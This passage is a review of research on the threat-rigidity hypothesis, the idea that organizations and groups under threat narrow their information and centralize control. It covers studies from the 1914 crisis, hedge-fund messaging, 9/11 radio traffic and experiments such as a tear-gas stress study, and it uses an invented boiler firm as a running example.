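# Threat-rigidity: how organizations centralize and narrow their information in a crisis

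## What the threat-rigidity hypothesis says

The threat-rigidity hypothesis holds that when people and organizations expect serious harm, their behavior becomes less varied. They take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on what they already know how to do. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the hypothesis in 1981 in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a review article in which they argued that individuals, groups and organizations all show this pattern.

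Management scholars have used the idea widely since then, though not always carefully. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of this work and found that it was not faithful to the theory's assumptions and core arguments. The 1981 article qualifies both the claim that threat makes organizations rigid and the claim that rigidity is a mistake. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary for people who work with teams, the article predicts that a group will close ranks when it blames the threat on something outside itself and thinks it can win. It predicts that rigidity will do harm when the world has changed so much that old responses no longer work.

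### Threat and crisis

In this literature, a threat is a situation in which decision makers expect harm to the vital interests of a person, a group or an organization. In *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, Amabile and Conti (1999) apply the theory to layoffs at a large electronics company. They give the 1981 definition in nearly those terms and specify that the harm comes from an external event or circumstance. Because the definition depends on what decision makers expect, a sound bank is under threat if its directors believe a false rumor about a run. A bank whose loans are quietly going bad is in danger, but it is not under threat until somebody senior notices.

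An organizational crisis threatens high-priority values, restricts the time for a response and comes as a surprise. Charles Hermann, who came to the subject from international relations, gave this definition in his 1963 article *Some Consequences of Crisis Which Limit the Viability of Organizations*, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). Hermann used "surprise" to mean that the organization had not recognized that such a thing could happen, a stronger condition than having no plan for it. Pearson and Clair, in a 1998 article in the same collection, added that nobody is sure what caused the event, what it will do or how to resolve it.

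Most threats are not crises. A newspaper that loses a few percent of its readers every year faces a threat, but the loss is expected and the newspaper has years to respond. The difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because a shortage of time can by itself reduce consultation. Someone with an hour to decide will call fewer colleagues than someone with a week, whether or not they are frightened, so a study of a crisis cannot easily separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of fear.

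### From threat to familiar behavior

In the 1981 model, a threat leads to two changes. The first is restriction of information, in which decision makers use fewer sources and channels, consider fewer alternatives, and rely more on prior knowledge. The second is constriction of control, in which influence and decision rights concentrate in fewer people, usually higher up. Researchers mostly measure constriction of control as centralization, the degree to which the people at the top of an organization, or one member of a group, make the decisions. In small groups they also look for directive leadership, in which a leader decides for subordinates, gives detailed instructions and expects compliance.

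Both branches lead to what psychologists call the dominant response, the best-learned or most habitual one available. In a person this may be a drilled skill, while in an organization it is usually a routine, an established way of carrying out a task, such as a standard recall procedure or a hiring freeze. If few alternatives reach the people who decide, they have little to weigh against the one they already have in mind, and if few people decide, the group has fewer habits and experiences to draw on.

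Centralized control and narrowed information can each occur without the other. A chief executive can make every decision alone and still read widely, and a committee can still vote when all its members rely on the same report. Evidence that threatened firms centralize is therefore not evidence that they use less information.

Narrowed information and tightened control can also occur together. Kamphuis (2010), a presentation on military command, describes a company command that mistook a large ambush in Iraq for a small hit-and-run attack. It fitted conflicting reports into that first reading and ordered its quick reaction force to drive straight into the ambush. It also declined valuable help from the battalion, which Kamphuis attributes to a drive to stay in control and keep others from interfering. This example doesn't show how often commanders under fire behave this way, or whether this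 command would have accepted help in calmer conditions.

Calder Boilers, an invented example, employs 400 people and makes gas boilers for houses, which it sells to builders. In a normal month its managing director hears from the sales team, the service engineers, a trade association and two outside advisers, and her department heads spend their budgets as they see fit. One spring, orders fall by a fifth. Within weeks she reads little besides the daily order count. The advisers' contracts lapse, and she must approve all but the smallest purchases. The firm then repeats what got it through the last downturn by offering builders a discount, stopping overtime and postponing new products.

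### Why individuals might narrow

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton made a separate argument at each level. For individuals, they drew on experiments about psychological stress, most of them from the 1940s and 1950s. They argued that a person under stress attends to fewer things and reverts to their most practiced response. This may be harmless or even helpful on a well-drilled task, but on an unfamiliar problem the practiced response is often wrong, and the person has stopped noticing the cues that would reveal this.

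Psychologists were already familiar with the pairing of threat and rigidity by 1981. Pally (1955) had published *Cognitive rigidity as a function of threat* in the *Journal of Personality*. The 1981 article added the claim that something similar happens to collections of people.

At Calder, the head of sales built his career on winning back builders with discounts. When orders fall, he first thinks of a discount and looks most closely at the figures that help him decide how large it should be. He is slower to ask whether builders still want boilers.

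### Why groups might close ranks

At the group level, the argument is more about cohesion and conformity than about stress on individual members. When members trace a threat to an outside source and believe they can overcome it, they draw closer together, support their existing leaders and press one another to agree. Because they want consensus, they ignore solutions that diverge from the emerging view and give less weight to the people who favor them. Dominant members gain influence. Psych Safety notes that these changes come with things that feel like virtues at the time, presumably including loyalty and unity, so the group has little reason to see a problem.

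This led Staw, Sandelands and Dutton to examine groupthink, Irving Janis's theory that close-knit groups make poor decisions because their members value unanimity over a realistic look at the alternatives. Janis treated cohesion as a central cause, but they pointed out that every case he used to build the theory also involved an external threat, which might be what starts the process. They also cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

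The disagreement matters in practice because a committee of near-strangers should be fairly safe from the process if cohesion starts it, but not if threat does. The cases all involve both threat and cohesion, so they cannot show which was responsible. An experiment found that cohesion alone did no damage, but that leaves open whether threat alone would or whether it takes both.

### Why organizations might centralize

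At the organizational level, the threat is typically scarce resources, new competition or a shrinking market. Messages multiply and overload communication channels, so people simplify what they pass on and rely on what they already know. Authority moves toward the top and procedures become more formal. Managers also conserve resources by cutting costs and pursuing efficiency. Amabile and Conti quote the 1981 paper's term for this combination, a "mechanistic shift". Organization theorists usually call a firm mechanistic when it runs on hierarchy and fixed rules.

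The causes here differ from those at the other two levels. A stressed person takes in less information because their attention narrows. An organization may do so because too many messages reach too few people, which could happen even if those people were calm. Cost-cutting may have a simpler explanation, since a firm with less money has to spend less. Calder's managing director might stop overtime for that reason alone. The threat-rigidity account applies only if something more is happening, for example if she cuts sooner or deeper than the lost orders require, or repeats her last cuts without asking whether the same things are expendable now.

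Hermann had set out much of the organizational argument eighteen years earlier, linking crisis to seven other variables in fourteen propositions. In his model, a crisis directly reduces the number of communication channels in use and leads to a "contraction of authority". That term covers three changes: decisions move up the hierarchy, fewer people take part in them, or the same people have to decide more often. The first two amount to constriction of control as defined above, but the third is closer to overwork.

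Concentrating authority in fewer people then puts those people under stress. They consult even fewer information channels, come into conflict with other units and begin to withdraw from their own tasks. Conflict and withdrawal elsewhere in the organization close more channels. The leaders end up with less of the feedback that would show them their response is failing, even though the situation is new and their response is partly trial and error.

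Hermann also addressed why people in crises often complain of too much information. He argued that the number of channels falls, but the load on each remaining channel may rise to the point of overload. For example, a director can be overwhelmed by messages that all come from the same two departments.

He backed the propositions with cases and a few figures. The psychologist Dean Pruitt, who interviewed officials at the US State Department, found that they consulted fewer people as time pressure increased, a relationship significant at the .02 level. Pruitt also found that the more danger a problem posed to American objectives, the higher the rank of the official who approved the response. The sociologist Morris Janowitz observed that as a military situation turns into a crisis, officers find it easier to claim that new problems lie outside their jurisdiction and need orders from above, so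 control moves up without any leader seeking it.

Two of Hermann's historical cases show the harm that losing communication channels can do. In the first month of the First World War, General Joseph Joffre and the French General Staff held to their planned offensive and neglected field commanders who tried to warn them that the Germans might envelop the French line. In 1960, after an American U-2 spy plane came down in the Soviet Union, a small group met with the president and decided that all statements should come from the State Department. News of the decision reached the White House press secretary late, and he announced that NASA would issue bulletins too.

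Hermann also proposed that leaders under stress change the organization's standards, by which he meant anything from production targets to its basic purpose, so his model does not end in rigidity. The American Red Cross, for example, took up public health as a new program when its membership declined after the First World War, which is hard to describe as a familiar response. Hermann wrote that a crisis can bring an organization closer together and prompt suitable innovations, but he chose to discuss only the processes that do damage, and he described his cases as illustrative rather than conclusive. They show that crises sometimes reduce the number of people who make decisions, but not how often that number stays the same or grows.

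### Incremental and radical change

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argue that whether a rigid response helps depends on the kind of change behind the threat. If the change is incremental, the new situation resembles earlier ones, and a response that worked before may be the right one. Under radical change, prior learning no longer applies, so falling back on it makes the threat worse. Psych Safety reports that the three researchers called the effect two-edged because it raises an organization's potential both to survive and to fail.

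Suppose Calder's orders fell because a rival cut its prices. The managing director knows this kind of trouble. A quick discount, tight control of cash and one person in charge of both may well carry the firm through, and a month of open debate about the future of home heating would have been a harmful distraction. Now suppose orders fell because the government announced that new houses may no longer have gas boilers. Calder reacts in the same way. It offers builders a discount on boilers they will soon be unable to install, and it saves money by postponing new products, the only work that could have helped.

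The two situations can look alike to the managing director because the daily order count falls by a fifth in both. The service engineers or the trade association could have told her which one she was in, but she has stopped consulting them.

Later writers have often kept the claim that rigidity does harm and neglected the claim that it can help. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) observed that threat-rigidity had acquired a pejorative meaning that its authors never intended. Other writers still limit when rigidity does harm, but they change the conditions. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, acknowledges that learned responses can be effective but says rigidity is often maladaptive when the threat is large, unforeseen and new. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) applies the warning to a crisis that is new, large or both.

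Size is a doubtful addition because the 1981 argument holds that novelty makes old learning useless, and a threat can be enormous without being novel. A town that floods badly every few years may do best to repeat what it did last time, with the same people in charge. Even a small change in a regulation can leave a firm with no established response that fits. A separate empirical literature examines whether central control improves results.

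### When threat loosens control

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted the opposite of closing ranks when members of a group blame the threat on their own deficiencies or do not expect to overcome it. In either case, cohesion would fall, leadership would become unstable, dissent would appear and control would loosen. Psych Safety says people usually forget this part of the model.

The prediction is plausible. An outside enemy gives members a shared purpose and a reason to follow whoever is already in charge. If the group's own mistakes caused the trouble, its leaders probably made some of them. If defeat looks certain, members gain little by going along with the plan and may benefit from leaving early or backing a different leader.

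This is slightly at odds with defining a threat as an external event, but the two are compatible if we separate the event from the explanation people give for it. At Calder the event is the fall in orders, which is external under either explanation. If the department heads agree that a subsidized foreign rival caused it, they should rally around the managing director. If they believe that builders left because she shipped a faulty boiler last winter, they should start arguing, and they may openly resist her demand to sign every purchase. The heads could reach the first explanation in March and the second in June, so the same threat might first unite the firm and then divide it.

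The older experiments had produced conflicting results on whether stress increases hostility within a group. Robert Hamblin had groups play a game against the clock and, for half of them, changed the scoring rules midway without warning so that high scores became impossible. Members of these groups showed far more verbal antagonism toward one another than members of the control groups (significant at the .0002 level). In other experiments of his, members changed their leader when the group could not find a solution. John Lanzetta, however, found that disagreements, arguments and aggression declined as stress on a group increased.

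Hermann, who reported all of these, offered two ways to reconcile them. The first was that mild stress might work differently from acute stress. He took this idea from Paul Torrance, who concluded from the small-group research that a leader under severe enough stress either takes all power from the others or gives up the role. The second was that an isolated laboratory group might behave differently from a unit inside an organization that already has its factions. A third possibility follows from the 1981 argument. Hamblin had made success impossible, so his groups were in the position in which members stop expecting to win. This explanation fits the results, but it was made after the fact, and it would take an experiment that varied blame and expected success separately to show that they make the difference. Researchers later tested the reversal directly.

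Hermann similarly proposed that a crisis produces withdrawal and sharpens existing conflicts more readily when an organization was already poorly integrated, meaning that only weak forces kept its units working toward common goals. Calder's fate would then depend on how well the department heads got along in the good years, whereas on the 1981 view it would depend on how they explain the bad year. Both could be true, and a firm with a history of feuds is presumably quicker to blame its own people.

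### A proposition built from other people's data

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton reviewed research that others had done for other purposes and collected no new data. They noticed that the findings were similar and proposed a single pattern to explain them. This is a respectable way to build a theory, but the article can't also count as a test of it.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton conceded that the studies they combined used overlapping rather than equivalent notions of threat and control, and that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. The notions of control differ most. In an organization, constriction of control means that decision rights move up a hierarchy. A single person has no hierarchy, so the term can only be an analogy at the individual level.

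Rigidity at one level also doesn't guarantee rigidity at the next. Suppose each department head at Calder falls back on habit: the head of sales offers a discount, the chief engineer starts redesigning the burner, and the head of finance freezes hiring. Each is behaving rigidly, but the firm is trying three things at once. It becomes rigid only if one person's habit prevails over the others, which requires control to have tightened already. If the heads instead blame the managing director and go their own ways, the company could act in more varied ways under threat than it did before, even though nobody has had a new idea.

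The qualifications also make the hypothesis harder to test than its short version. A researcher who finds that a threatened group loosened control can say that its members must have blamed themselves, and one who finds that rigidity helped can say that the change must have been incremental. Such explanations can fit almost any result, so they are informative only if someone, before the outcome is known, measures what the members believed and judges how much the situation differed from earlier ones. In their 2025 review, DeBode and colleagues still asked for much of this groundwork: a clearer account of which threats produce rigid responses, more attention to the conditions under which they do, and methods that can follow the effects across levels and over time.

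## How threat narrows the information an organization uses

An organization under threat might come to use less information in four ways. Its channels may overload and lose messages. Its members may consult fewer sources. People who disagree may keep quiet, or others may give their objections little weight. Or leaders may receive all the information but dwell on some topics and neglect others. Each problem calls for a different remedy, and a researcher would need different evidence to detect each one.

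When an organization is overloaded, people send more information than anyone reads. At Calder Boilers, the service engineers would keep filing reports, but these would sit unopened in the managing director's inbox with three hundred other messages. If she were consulting fewer sources instead, there would be no backlog. She would stop phoning the trade association, and she might talk as much as ever, but mostly to her head of finance.

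Missing dissent is harder to spot because the same people may still be consulted. Every department head attends the Monday meeting, but the one who thinks builders are giving up on gas doesn't say so. A researcher would have to compare what the heads believed privately with what they said in the meeting. If the managing director's attention has narrowed instead, the reports still arrive and the heads speak up, but she asks mostly about cash and hardly ever about customers.

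### Useful filtering and lost information

Narrowing information does not necessarily do harm. A manager dealing with a factory fire can safely ignore the trade press that day. Filtering is harmful when it removes information that would have changed the decision, and useful otherwise. To tell which has happened, a researcher needs to know what people left out and what they would have decided with it, which can't be learned by counting messages.

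Research on stress suggests that both happen. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, described the general finding as an inverted U, in which performance on many tasks improves as stress rises to a certain point and then worsens. The narrowing of attention described earlier would fit this curve if mild stress makes people ignore distractions and severe stress makes them ignore evidence as well.

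George, a political scientist who studied how governments manage crises, warned that the curve's turning point differs between people, tasks and groups. A chief executive therefore can't use the curve to judge whether she has passed that point. He also noted that most experiments used students, often working alone on simpler problems than those policymakers face. A political leader has advisers and a bureaucracy, which may make up for the leader's narrowed attention or add failures of their own.

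### Less information or closer contacts

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested the group version of the 1981 hypothesis in *Group Decision Making Under Threat* (1985). They manipulated the threat facing 24 groups in a management simulation called Tycoon and measured how much information the groups used. Groups under threat used less information, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that control becomes more centralized under threat, but the experiment did not find this.

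So a group can narrow its information without any one member taking over. The null result on control is weaker evidence than the positive result on information. With only 24 groups, a modest shift in influence would be easy to miss, and a team in a business game has no higher ranks to pass decisions to. A fall in the amount of information used also does not show whether the groups left out anything they needed.

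In *Social Networks Under Stress*, Romero, Uzzi and Kleinberg (2016) used a hedge fund's message records to study whom people turn to when something goes wrong. They examined about 22 million instant messages from 2010 and 2011 among 184 employees and more than 8,400 outside contacts. For each stock on each day, they mapped who had exchanged messages mentioning it. They compared ordinary days with days of a price shock, typically a move of more than 5 percent after three days of smaller moves.

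After a shock, more employees discussed the stock. They relied more on the colleagues they already messaged most often, and those colleagues were more likely to be in touch with one another. A smaller share of the pairs in contact included an outsider. The researchers call this pattern "turtling up". Most of the measures returned to their averages within one or two days.

A fall in the outside share does not necessarily mean that traders consulted fewer outsiders. The share also falls if employees start many more conversations with each other and only a few more with outsiders. The fall was also small. With the stock, the day of the week and general market volatility held constant, the coefficients imply that a 10 percent price move went with a drop of at most about one percentage point in the outside share. Traders also use telephones, news services and price screens, none of which appear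 in the message records. The traders therefore seem to have shifted toward close contacts, but it is unclear whether they used less information overall.

It isn't clear that threat caused the shift, either. The same changes followed both price rises and price falls. A rise can be bad news for a fund that has bet on a fall, and earlier experiments had found that price changes produce physical signs of stress in traders. But employees used more words for anxiety, anger and sadness when prices fell, and more positive words when prices rose. If fear had caused the change in contacts, one would expect a larger change when prices fell. A surprising price move gives colleagues a reason to confer whether or not it frightens them.

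Romero and colleagues also checked how well the firm timed its trades. They counted a trade as badly timed if any price the next day would have been better, which was true of about 20 percent of purchases and 23 percent of sales. The pattern of contacts predicted the badly timed trades better than price changes did. This doesn't show that turtling up caused the bad timing, and the researchers left open whether turtling up helped or hurt the firm's performance.

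Disaster research contains a similar ambiguity. In *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises*, Dynes and Quarantelli (1976) set out propositions based largely on field studies by the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University. They reported that members of an organization consult each other less before acting in a crisis, but they also proposed that consultation within groups increases under stress. Both could be true if people confer more with whoever is beside them and less with the rest of the organization, much as the traders seem to have done.

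The propositions summarize cases without giving rates, so they can't confirm this reading. They do indicate that acting with little consultation gets people and equipment to work quickly, but that the parts of the organization coordinate badly when many people decide separately. People under stress don't always stop listening, however. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) argued from small-group experiments that both leaders and members become more receptive to information from others.

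### Overload and reliance on a few people

In Hermann's account of crisis, described earlier, fewer channels are used and each carries more messages. Part of this account matches what happened in Europe in the summer of 1914. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) analyzed published documents from the governments of Austria-Hungary, France, Britain, Germany and Russia from 27 June to 4 August. Coders scored the documents for leaders' statements about matters such as time pressure and their alternatives, with an intercoder reliability of 0.87.

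For several of his tests, Holsti divided the documents into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text. The periods just before the war are shorter than the early ones, so the governments were producing more text per day as the threat of war grew.

Officials can receive more messages in a crisis without being overloaded. A foreign minister who received twice as many telegrams may have missed half of them, or he may have hired another clerk to help read them. Holsti proposed a hypothesis about overload but acknowledged that it required a quantitative definition, which he had not settled on. To show overload, a historian would need to find telegrams that arrived in time, mattered to the decision and went unread.

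Overload is most likely where many messages pass through a few people. Radio traffic at the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 followed this pattern. *Calling The Dead* (Livas, Renshaw and Butts, 2023) used call records from 17 units of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, covering up to three and a half hours after the first plane struck at 8:46 a.m. Much of each unit's traffic ran through a few hubs, people who exchanged calls with many others. Some hubs held official coordinating posts, but most had become hubs without one.

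A hub can be a useful filter, since one person who hears from everybody can pass on what matters and hold back the rest. But that person is also a bottleneck and a single point of failure. An earlier analysis of these records found that removing the hubs from the network badly damaged a unit's ability to pass messages along, though the analysis didn't let the remaining people adjust.

Livas and colleagues tested what would happen if the remaining members of a unit could adjust after others were disabled. Using statistical models of how each unit's members chose whom to call, they kept the first half of the real calls, disabled between 5 and 50 percent of the people, and simulated 600 more calls. The remaining members did not know who had been disabled, so they could waste calls on people who would never answer.

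Losing hubs and official coordinators was especially harmful in these simulations too, but the units reorganized. Compared with simulations without losses, on average more people took part, more pairs were in contact, and the traffic depended less on hubs. Random losses, however, left the traffic more concentrated, unlike the loss of hubs or coordinators. Units trained for emergencies adapted more slowly than other units.

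These results suggest that an organization that has come to depend on a few people can recover from losing them, at least if its members keep behaving as they did in the first hours. They don't show that the threat created the dependence, because the researchers had no radio records from an ordinary day, when much of the traffic may also have gone through a few people. The simulations also track who called whom but not what they said, so they can't show whether better-connected units were better informed.

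### When nobody objects

One of Holsti's notes on 1914 describes ministers who probably had relevant information but did not share it. On 25 July, Tsar Nicholas II approved his ministers' resolutions on mobilizing four military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added "and Baltic" in his own hand. According to the historian Luigi Albertini, whom Holsti quotes, none of the ministers pointed out to the Tsar that mobilizing the Baltic fleet was a hostile act toward Germany. The Kaiser then cited Russian torpedo boats in the Baltic as a reason to bring his fleet home from Norway.

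The ministers may have been afraid to correct the Tsar, but they may equally have failed to notice the problem or thought he was right. They withheld dissent only in the first case, and the minutes would look the same in all three. A few days later, the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, deliberately cut off a line of communication. After he and a general had browbeaten the Tsar into ordering general mobilization, Sazonov told the chief of staff to give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, presumably so that news of a change of mind could not reach him. This had little to do with stressed people losing track of information, since Sazonov knew exactly what he did not want the chief of staff to hear.

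Experiments on groupthink can help show whether threat harms a group's decisions by itself or only together with cohesion, a question the earlier dispute with Janis left open. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) gave groups labels to make them more cohesive and threatened their members' self-esteem. Together, these produced the poor decisions that Janis had described.

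The members' own accounts fit the theory less well. Janis's symptoms include self-censorship and pressure on dissenters, so if silence were responsible, members of the worst groups should have reported more of both. Threat and cohesion each affected some of the reported symptoms, but combining them had no additional effect. People may not notice themselves keeping quiet. In a further experiment, some groups had an excuse available in case they did badly, and the results supported a different explanation, that members of a threatened group try to protect its good image. On that view, an objection is unwelcome because it makes the group look bad, and an excuse lessens the damage.

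*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports a simulation in which groups clashed over values and scarce resources. Problem solving worsened in groups whose perceived threat increased greatly, whether their cohesion rose or stayed stable. It also worsened in groups with high and rising cohesion, regardless of how much the threat had grown. Either a large increase in threat or high and rising cohesion seems to have been enough to impair problem solving. But the study compared changes over time and did not assign groups to a level of threat, so groups that were solving problems badly may have felt more threatened as a result.

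Groupthink research is also hard to read as evidence for threat-rigidity. Turner's *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* lists insulation from experts and limited search for information among the conditions that Janis thought make groupthink likely. In the threat-rigidity hypothesis, threat causes the limited search. A committee that meets in secret, hears no outside experts and decides badly fits both accounts. To tell which account applies, we would need to know whether the committee had stopped hearing experts before the threat appeared.

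### What leaders attend to

In several of the documents Holsti cites, the writers treat one side as having no choice and the other as free to stop the war. According to a German document, Austria-Hungary had to either enforce its demands or give up its status as a great power. A document in the British collection described France as bound by its alliance to fight. The Kaiser told the Tsar that it was still in the Tsar's power to avert disaster, and Berlin believed that a serious word from London to Russia and France would calm things at once. Governments have reasons to say such things in public, but Holsti found that documents meant only for internal circulation did not differ materially from the rest.

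Stress may not fully explain why these leaders saw so few options, because some options were missing. Russian generals resisted mobilizing against Austria alone because they had no plan for doing so, and the German chief of staff told the Kaiser that he could not improvise an attack in the east with an army of a million. German leaders also knew that they could not win a war on two fronts, so they had the most important bad news. The sociologist Theodore Abel, whom Holsti cites as a dissenter, held that governments weigh a decision for war carefully and reach it long before the fighting starts. If he was right, letters from the last week would show leaders defending a choice they had already made.

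In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored diplomatic messages for complexity. Messages at the low end of the scale were simple and rigid and used little information, while those at the high end were flexible, drew fine distinctions and used a lot. Messages from government leaders were significantly less complex in the crises of 1914 and 1950, which ended in war, than in those of 1911, 1948 and 1962, which did not. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 but rose during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

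The leaders of 1962 arguably faced at least as great a threat as those of 1914. Severe threat therefore doesn't always simplify what leaders write, and something else must determine when it does. Simpler thinking may have made war more likely, but leaders who had already decided on war would have had less reason to write about alternatives. A comparison of two crises that ended in war and three that did not can't separate these explanations.

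*Crisis and the Content of Managerial Communications* (D'Aveni and MacMillan, 1990) compared what top managers of surviving and failing firms wrote in their letters to shareholders. When demand fell, managers of surviving firms paid more attention to the critical parts of the world outside the firm. Managers of failing firms neglected customers and demand, and wrote more about internal matters and the resources coming into the firm. These findings show a change in what managers paid attention to, but not necessarily in how much information they had.

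If neglecting customers helped cause these firms to fail, they were losing information they needed, not usefully filtering it. But shareholder letters are public and written partly to reassure, so managers may leave out falling orders that they are watching closely. A firm close to bankruptcy also has urgent reasons to think about money and supplies. The managers may also have changed. *Top Team Deterioration as Part of the Downward Spiral* compared 57 large bankruptcies with 57 matched survivors and found that the makeup of the failing firms' top teams diverged increasingly from that of the survivors over their last five years. Some letters that neglected customers may therefore have come from teams that no longer included anyone who knew customers well.

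## Whether small groups hand control to their leaders under threat

A large organization centralizes control by moving decisions up the hierarchy. A team of three has hardly any hierarchy, so it can centralize control only through changes in how its members treat one another. Followers may defer more, accepting the leader's judgment in place of their own or leaving decisions to the leader. Leaders may listen less, asking for fewer opinions or rejecting more of those they get. The threat-rigidity hypothesis implies that both changes happen in a small group under threat, but either can occur without the other.

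At Calder Boilers, the head of finance might stop arguing about discounts even though the managing director still asks what he thinks. Or he might keep arguing, but she stops inviting him to the meetings where she sets prices. She gains control either way, but encouraging him to speak up would help only in the first case.

A test has to measure both the leader's and the members' willingness to give way, because the changes can cancel out. Suppose that in a normal month the managing director wins six of every ten disagreements with her head of finance. After orders fall, both become more willing to give way, so she may still win six in ten. A researcher who asked only whether he had become more deferential would wrongly conclude that the firm had centralized. A single score for the whole group could hide both changes, which is one possible reason why the Tycoon simulation showed no centralization.

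### Evidence from cockpits and early experiments

Driskell and Salas cite Foushee and Helmreich's observation that junior airline crew members are more hesitant to question the captain in an emergency and sometimes keep valuable information to themselves. In a simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer failed to take control. The captain's incapacity was itself the emergency, so the study shows how strong deference to the captain can be, but not how much of it came from stress.

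A captain can also shut out a copilot who does speak up. Foushee reported that one copilot gave repeated advisories and the captain answered, "Just look out the damn window." Teaching that copilot to be more assertive would have done little good. Katz found that assertiveness training led lower-status members to take a somewhat larger part in a group's work, but the higher-status members reacted with considerable hostility. Driskell and Salas concluded that training has to change the behavior of both higher- and lower-status members.

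Several early experiments looked mainly at followers. In *Leadership and Crisis* (1958), Robert Hamblin found that members under stress were more likely to accept their leader's suggestions. Hermann reported that Hamblin's groups also replaced leaders who could not find a solution. A group can therefore give its leader more influence without giving that person lasting control.

Klein found in 1976 that, under certain conditions, members of groups under stress attributed more responsibility to their leaders. In 1977, Worchel, Andreoli and Folger found that members of competing groups named fewer people as leaders than members of cooperating groups did. Both findings concern how members saw their leaders, so neither shows what the leaders did with advice. Competition also may not represent threat well, since people can compete without expecting serious harm.

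Two other researchers found signs that leaders became more open under stress. Paul Torrance observed that members of stressed military teams deferred more willingly to a leader, but that leaders felt a stronger need to seek other people's judgments. In John Lanzetta's four-person groups, stress led to more opinion seeking and general discussion, and to fewer competitive acts related to leadership.

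### The tear-gas experiment

Driskell and Salas designed their 1991 experiment to decide between two accounts of how stress affects small groups. Stress might centralize authority, making followers more receptive to their leader and the leader less receptive to them, or it might make everyone more receptive.

Their participants were 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each sat alone in a room and met his partner over closed-circuit television, but the partner was actually a man on videotape. The researchers introduced him to some participants as Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and to others as Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. Participants rated the seaman as less capable than the lieutenant, so rank had the intended effect.

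The researchers also randomly assigned participants to a stressful or a normal version of the task. In the stressful version, they told each man that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room while he worked. They never released any gas, but warning signs and exhaust vents made the threat believable, and the students knew and disliked similar drills from their training. They also told each man in this version that only his own final score would count as the team's score. Men in the stressful version reported feeling more panicky than the others.

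The task consisted of 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns. The participant chose the pattern he thought contained more white, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final choice. The researchers arranged for the partner to disagree on most slides. They measured the proportion of disagreements after which the participant kept his first choice, so a lower proportion means he yielded more often.

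| Participant's rank relative to his partner | Kept his own answer, no stress | Kept his own answer, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | .570 | .411 |
| Higher | .733 | .595 |

Men who outranked their partner kept their own answer more often, with or without stress. Stress also affected how often the men kept their own answer, and both effects were significant at the .001 level. The effect of stress did not differ significantly between the ranks (p = .79), since a difference at least as large as the observed one would often arise by chance.

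The lower-ranking men yielded in 43 percent of disagreements without stress and 59 percent with it, as the centralization account predicts. The account also predicts that stress would make the higher-ranking men keep their own answer more often, but the rate fell from 73 percent to 60 percent. Higher-ranking men who expected tear gas yielded about as often as lower-ranking men who were not under stress.

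The experiment thus supports the claim that followers defer more under stress, but contradicts the claim that leaders become less open to followers' views. The hierarchy remained, however, with a gap between the ranks of 16 percentage points without stress and 18 with it. In a real pair that had to agree on one answer, the officer would presumably have prevailed about as often as before, because stress made both men more willing to give way.

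### Yielding and listening

Driskell and Salas offered two explanations for the greater receptivity. People unsure of their own judgment may want to compare it with other people's, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences, or they may want to share the responsibility. The design can't separate these explanations, because the men who expected tear gas were also those whose score alone would count.

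Sole responsibility also makes the experiment an odd model of a follower. A seaman whose captain makes the final decision can defer by saying nothing. In the stressful version, even the lower-ranking participant had the final say for his team, so he deferred by choosing to use the officer's answer, not by leaving the decision to someone else.

The videotape limits what the result shows about leaders. The taped partner gave an answer on every slide, and the participant saw it whether or not he wanted to. Outside the laboratory, a leader can avoid advice by not asking for it, and a frightened subordinate may offer none. The partner also could not give reasons or lose patience, so the men saw only another person's answer on a screen. An AI adviser would give them roughly the same thing, but the experiment did not test whether people would defer to a machine.

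Participants could not work out a right answer for the checkerboards. The researchers had chosen slides on which people picked each pattern about half the time, so that only rank and stress would influence the choice. But this meant that participants also lost nothing by yielding. A man anxious about gas may simply have cared less which pattern he chose, or trusted his eyes less.

Driskell and Salas thought there were very few real situations in which a leader would do harm by giving more consideration to other members' contributions. They may be right, but their measure can't distinguish considering a subordinate's answer from copying it. A leader who listens well changes his mind more often when his subordinate is right than when his subordinate is wrong. To detect this, the researchers would have needed slides with one correct answer that participants had some chance of seeing.

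They did identify one risk for leaders who become more receptive. If followers leave more decisions to a leader who is also paying attention to more of their suggestions, both changes add to the leader's workload. They recommended training that lets leaders practice under this load.

### Teams that expected to lose oxygen

Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, objected that tasks such as choosing the whiter pattern involve no real teamwork, because the members don't depend on one another and the problem is too simple to require much discussion. He therefore had three-person teams plan how to evacuate a group of people from hostile territory.

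Each member had a separate role and information that the others lacked. One handled intelligence, such as the safety of the roads, and another handled logistics, such as vehicles and road conditions. The third ran operations and led the team. During the exercise, they communicated by e-mail and received a stream of messages about rebels, snow and broken-down vehicles, along with irrelevant news from home.

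The 81 participants were civilians who worked in a climate chamber and believed they were in a study of performance at high altitude. Half the teams expected the oxygen level to fall, to simulate a height of up to 6,000 meters, and heard a physician describe side effects such as heart palpitations, vomiting and fainting. The oxygen level never actually changed. Kamphuis compared 13 teams that expected it to fall with 13 that did not.

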